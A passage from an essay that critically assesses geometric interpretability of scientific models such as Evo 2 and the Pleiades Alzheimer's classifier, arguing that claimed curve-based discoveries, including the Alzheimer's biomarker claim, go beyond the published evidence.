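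The groups of co-active features in the atlas are too broad to identify a curve. Geneformer's layers have 6 to 12 groups each, so a typical group contains hundreds of features. Kendiukhov linked two features only if they were active together more often than chance. Features at opposite ends of a curve are rarely active together, so they would end up in the same group only through the features between them. Bhalla and colleagues instead used couplings that count mutual exclusion as well as co-activation as a link.

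Researchers could start by averaging each feature's activity over cells at each known stage of development and looking for features that peak at successive stages. As with the blood-cell map, they would need to compare the result with raw gene expression. To find curves for properties nobody has named, they would first have to group the features, then work out what changes along each curve.

A similar search is possible in Evo 2, because its layer 26 SAE is public as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. All of a genome comes from one species, so a direction that covers part of the evolutionary tree should be active across whole genomes in a group of related species, not just at particular genes. Neighbouring directions should cover overlapping groups. Directions that follow GC content would look similar, but they would also be active in distantly related species with the same GC content.

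## Arguments for and against geometry as a way to interpret scientific models

Searching for unknown curves is worthwhile only if scientists can learn something new from them. In May 2026, Goodfire claimed that this had already happened, with the discovery of "a previously-unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a clean curve" in a biological model. In Goodfire's earlier and more detailed account of that work, the curve plays a much smaller role. The broader case for geometry also depends on whether it explains how models compute, and on whether researchers can check it against known distances without limiting what they find.

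### Geometry as a model's data structures

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, makes the most ambitious argument for geometry. They think people can't fully understand a network's computation without understanding its representations, just as they couldn't fully work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. Programmers describe a program by its data structures, such as lists and tables, and the operations on them. Geiger and colleagues think of geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks. On this view, a full account of how Evo 2 predicts DNA must include how it arranges species.

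*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) supports part of this argument with a thought experiment about an SAE that reconstructs a model's activations perfectly and has an accurate label for every direction. Someone who knew only the labels and when each direction was active could build a copy of the activations with the directions in almost any arrangement. The weekdays would probably no longer be in order around a circle, and a model couldn't use the copy as easily. A list of features therefore leaves out important information about how the directions are arranged. Adding the full table of directions would restore the order, but Mendel argues that people don't understand such a table any better than the model's weights.

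Smith (2024) also doubts that a list of features can explain a model in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, for reasons that also count against relying on curves. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the model understands the feature. Similarly, a map of species inside Evo 2 doesn't explain how the model uses a species' position to predict the next letter. Smith recommends starting with what a part of a network does and using that to work out what it represents, because the part's function gives the representation its meaning.

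Some knowledge may also have no separate representation. A chess program can rank moves by applying an explicit rule or by searching many possible continuations. If the search favours moves that a rule would also favour, that rule isn't stored anywhere, so no curve or direction corresponds to it.

Geiger and colleagues' argument is most convincing where researchers have traced a model's computation as well as the shape of its representations. Researchers have done this for line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes another example, an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. No one appears to have done the same for the species map in Evo 2 or the blood-cell map in scGPT. For these two models, the argument is a good reason to study geometry, but it isn't evidence that geometry explains their predictions.

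### Known distances as a check and a limit

Goodfire tested its claim that Evo 2 has a general species map against the evolutionary tree, a more direct test than most interpretability results get. The claim would have failed if distances in the fitted subspace hadn't followed branch length for clades left out of the fit.

However, fitting to known distances also limits what the method can find. Goodfire chose which distances the subspace had to match, so the subspace is the model's version of a tree that biologists already had. Goodfire suggests studying genes next using Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions that biologists have already assigned.

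One reply is that researchers can learn from places where the model differs from the reference it is compared with. If the fitted map puts a bacterium much closer to some family than the published tree does, the tree could be wrong, the bacterium could have acquired genes from that family, or the two could share a genomic style. But the map could also be wrong. It fits clades left out of the fitting only loosely, so researchers would have many differences to sort through. The main outlier that Goodfire reports, the order Mycoplasmatales, was already known to be unusual.

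A better reply is that researchers can use a known structure to test methods that don't need one. They could search Evo 2 for curves and surfaces without using the tree, then check whether the search had found it. If it had, they would have more reason to trust the shapes that match nothing in the databases. Bhalla and colleagues' search of Llama found a curve for scientific uncertainty that nobody had specified. They could recognise what it represented by reading the text, but researchers might need a laboratory experiment to explain an unfamiliar curve in a DNA model.

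The objection is therefore strong against Goodfire's supervised method but much weaker against geometry in general. Of the discoveries claimed so far, only the one about Alzheimer's disease would directly counter it.

### The Alzheimer's biomarkers

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around clusters of proteins called nucleosomes, which partly protect it from the enzymes that cut it up. About 147 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) wrap around each nucleosome's core, and the linking stretch brings the total to about 167. Fragments about this long are therefore the most common in blood.

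Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, built the Pleiades models to process human DNA together with its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. According to *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, the largest version has 7 billion parameters and the training data contains 1.9 trillion tokens. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people. About half had the disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

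Goodfire and Prima Mente published their study of this classifier in January 2026 as a Goodfire company post, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Their probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately from the last layer of Pleiades, but predicted its location in the genome less accurately. They then trained an SAE and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

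The researchers then plotted fragments using three principal components and saw a U-shaped curve along which length changed smoothly. They measured how sharply the curve bent at each point to look for lengths that the model represents with unusual precision.

Finally, they built a much simpler classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven fragment-length statistics in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They kept the 11 selected in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data and combined them with logistic regression. They did the same for methylation and for estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. The table gives the results for 25 people from a separate cohort.

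| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing on new people, which is encouraging, but 25 people are too few to say how well it works or to be confident that it works better than methylation. The weak result for methylation may not hold in other samples either. *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions* used methylation to identify DNA from neurons and found more of this DNA in 35 people with Alzheimer's than in controls. The patients in that study, who had several different diseases, averaged almost eight years older than the controls, so age could explain part of the difference.

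The length-based findings may also be less new than Goodfire's title suggests. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exploratory study in which people with Alzheimer's had significantly lower concentrations of fragments at two characteristic lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. The January post makes the narrower claim that nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's, which may still be true.

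The differences in length may also have causes other than the disease. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* found that fragment lengths change with age in a study of 1,446 people. Liu and colleagues report that the type of blood tube and the delay before processing can also change fragment lengths, and that the proportion of short fragments rises within half an hour of a meal. Age is a less likely explanation in the training data, where patients and controls had similar ages. Goodfire also ranked each person's measurements across regions to reduce differences between batches of samples.

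The simple classifier was no better than guessing on a Parkinson's dataset, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire suggests this means the classifier might distinguish Alzheimer's from Parkinson's. A classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's, although it would be less likely to succeed on the separate Alzheimer's cohort. Goodfire acknowledges that its methods can't tell disease biology from artefacts of data collection. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* says that experimental validation is under way and a publication is forthcoming.

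### What the curve contributed

The researchers had identified fragment length from the SAE and the gradients before they examined the curve. They then used the curve to help choose size ranges for some of their seven statistics. One of these, the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, appeared unusually often among the 11 selected measurements.

That contribution is real but probably small. Biologists already knew the lengths of 147 and 167 base pairs, and cancer researchers had already linked short fragments to disease. Someone who knew only that length mattered would probably have tried similar ranges. Goodfire's customer page describes the work as four steps, none of which involves a curve: training SAEs, tracing predictions back to signals in the data, testing those signals on new patients, and ablating the strongest ones.

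The curve itself is also hard to interpret. PCA produces arches from almost any data that vary smoothly along an ordering, so the U shape isn't surprising. The January post also describes 167 base pairs, the most important length, as a minimum of curvature in the results but a peak in the discussion. Even if the model does represent this length more precisely, that could be because fragments of about this length are the most common in its blood data.

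Goodfire could measure how much the curve contributes by rebuilding the simple classifier twice, once with size ranges from textbooks and once with arbitrary ranges. If both worked as well as the original on a larger group of patients, the curve would have added nothing to the diagnosis.

The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, so interpretability did lead them to a hypothesis worth testing. But that hypothesis came mainly from the SAE and the gradients, and the claim that the researchers discovered the biomarkers as a curve goes beyond the published evidence.

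### Whether geometry describes the model or its data

Researchers may learn more about a model's training data than about the model by studying its geometry. Karkada and colleagues derived the ring of months from word statistics alone, and Geiger and colleagues agree that such shapes come from structure in the data. A commenter on Mendel's post adds that the correlations between all pairs of features determine their arrangement except for its rotation. A ring of months therefore contains no more information than a table of similarities between months, although it is much easier for a person to read.

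For discovery, this objection can seem like a point in geometry's favor. A biologist wants to learn about bacteria, and Evo 2 is useful because it was trained on more bacterial DNA than any person could read. If its geometry accurately reflects patterns in that DNA, it doesn't matter much whether the model uses the geometry to make predictions.

But if simple counts of short DNA sequences give the same map, the biologist may not need the model, since the counts are easier to compute and understand. The model is worth studying only where it finds a pattern that simpler methods miss, and it isn't clear that either the species map or the blood-cell map shows such a pattern. Some patterns also come from how the data was collected rather than from nature. If one hospital stores its blood samples for longer than another, a model may represent the difference between hospitals as clearly as the difference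 between diseases.

For auditing, the objection is much stronger. Two DNA models could arrange species in exactly the same way because they were trained on the same genomes. One might use the species to predict codons, while the other uses the codons in the previous few hundred letters without using its species map. Their predictions for natural DNA could be almost identical. But if a researcher gave them a bacterial genome containing a long artificial gene with human codon preferences, the first model would keep predicting bacterial codons and the second would soon start predicting human ones. An auditor who compared only the two maps would miss this difference. To find it, the auditor would have to change the species coordinates in each model and see which model's predictions changed.

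### The cost of finding curves

Finding and fitting a curve still takes skilled people a lot of time. Gurnee and colleagues say their line-breaking study proves that such structures exist but doesn't provide a general method for finding them. Goodfire says its work on Evo 2 required "substantial manual effort", even though the researchers knew which tree they were looking for.

Searching without a target can be even slower. One of the researchers who found the circular weekdays commented on Mendel's post that the team had looked through thousands of plots by eye. They examined 500 groups of SAE directions in GPT-2 and about 2,000 in Mistral 7B, where only the weekdays and the months looked clearly interesting. At half a minute per group, that would take about 21 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a discovery. The small number of finds is a bigger concern, although the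 commenter notes that the method may have missed some shapes or that the models may have been too small.

People also tend to notice shapes they expect. Mendel suggests that researchers were ready to spot circles because earlier work had shown networks using circles for arithmetic. Another commenter points out that a complicated four-dimensional shape could look like a circle in a two-dimensional plot. Goodfire has since collected many more examples from other studies, but these are all successes, so they don't show how many searches found nothing.

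Goodfire hopes that AI agents will do much of this work, but someone would still have to check the results. In Kendiukhov's automated search of single-cell models, few hypotheses survived the strictest control. The effort involved is a good reason to try simpler methods first. In the Alzheimer's study, researchers used an SAE and gradients to find the main lead, without having to recognise a shape. The objection about effort is probably the one most likely to weaken as tools improve.

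### The case for straight directions

Even Goodfire says that straight lines are much easier to work with than curves. For example, researchers can make a direction for truthfulness by averaging a model's activations for true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones. Adding this direction to an activation works well if the model represents truthfulness along a straight line. Smith's examples of straight directions that seem robust are the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic amplified in a version of Claude in 2024, and a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request.

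Linear methods have also done well in the scientific cases. Goodfire found its species map with a single linear projection, and the Alzheimer's classifier that worked on new people was a logistic regression with 11 inputs. The flat-plus-curved claim helps explain this success, since scientists can often ignore the curvature if most of the information they want is in the flat part.

Smith separates a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions, from a strong version, that they represent essentially everything this way. There is good evidence for the weak version. But finding many straight directions is poor evidence for the strong version, because researchers were using methods designed to find them. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong", and described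 SAEs as useful for exploration and approximation.

Olah and Engels et al. defend the broader linear hypothesis, which lets a feature occupy several dimensions as long as different features still add together. Smith warns that this hypothesis could become too flexible, because its defenders can answer almost any counterexample by loosening the definition of a feature.

Researchers can still test the claim that features add together. In Evo 2, they could calculate the average difference in activations between two species, first using only genes for ribosomes and then using only genes for transport proteins. If species and gene type add, the two results should be almost the same. A large discrepancy would mean that the broader hypothesis also fails for this case.

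The broader hypothesis also doesn't explain why a feature has a particular shape. It allows the weekdays to occupy a plane, but gives no reason for them to be in order around a circle. This matters for understanding how a model adds four days to Monday, though researchers who only want to read a date can usually ignore it.

### What each use would need

How much geometry matters depends on what a scientist wants to do with a model. In its study of Evo 2, Goodfire addresses only the first use in the table below and describes auditing and editing as goals for later work.

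| Use | Evidence needed | Would the flat part be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading known relations, such as how closely two species are related | Distances that match the ruler for groups left out of the fit, and do so better than simple statistics of the input | Usually, though it may lose differences between close relatives |
| Discovering unknown relations | A pattern that appears without labels, adds to what simpler analyses of the data show, and holds up in new data or experiments | Not reliably, because the new relation could be in the part left out |
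| Auditing predictions | Interventions showing what the model uses, including on unusual inputs | Only if changing the rest of the activation doesn't affect the predictions in question |
| Editing outputs | Edits that have the intended effect, work at intermediate values and leave other behaviour alone | Possibly for broad changes, but the path may still need to curve within the flat part |
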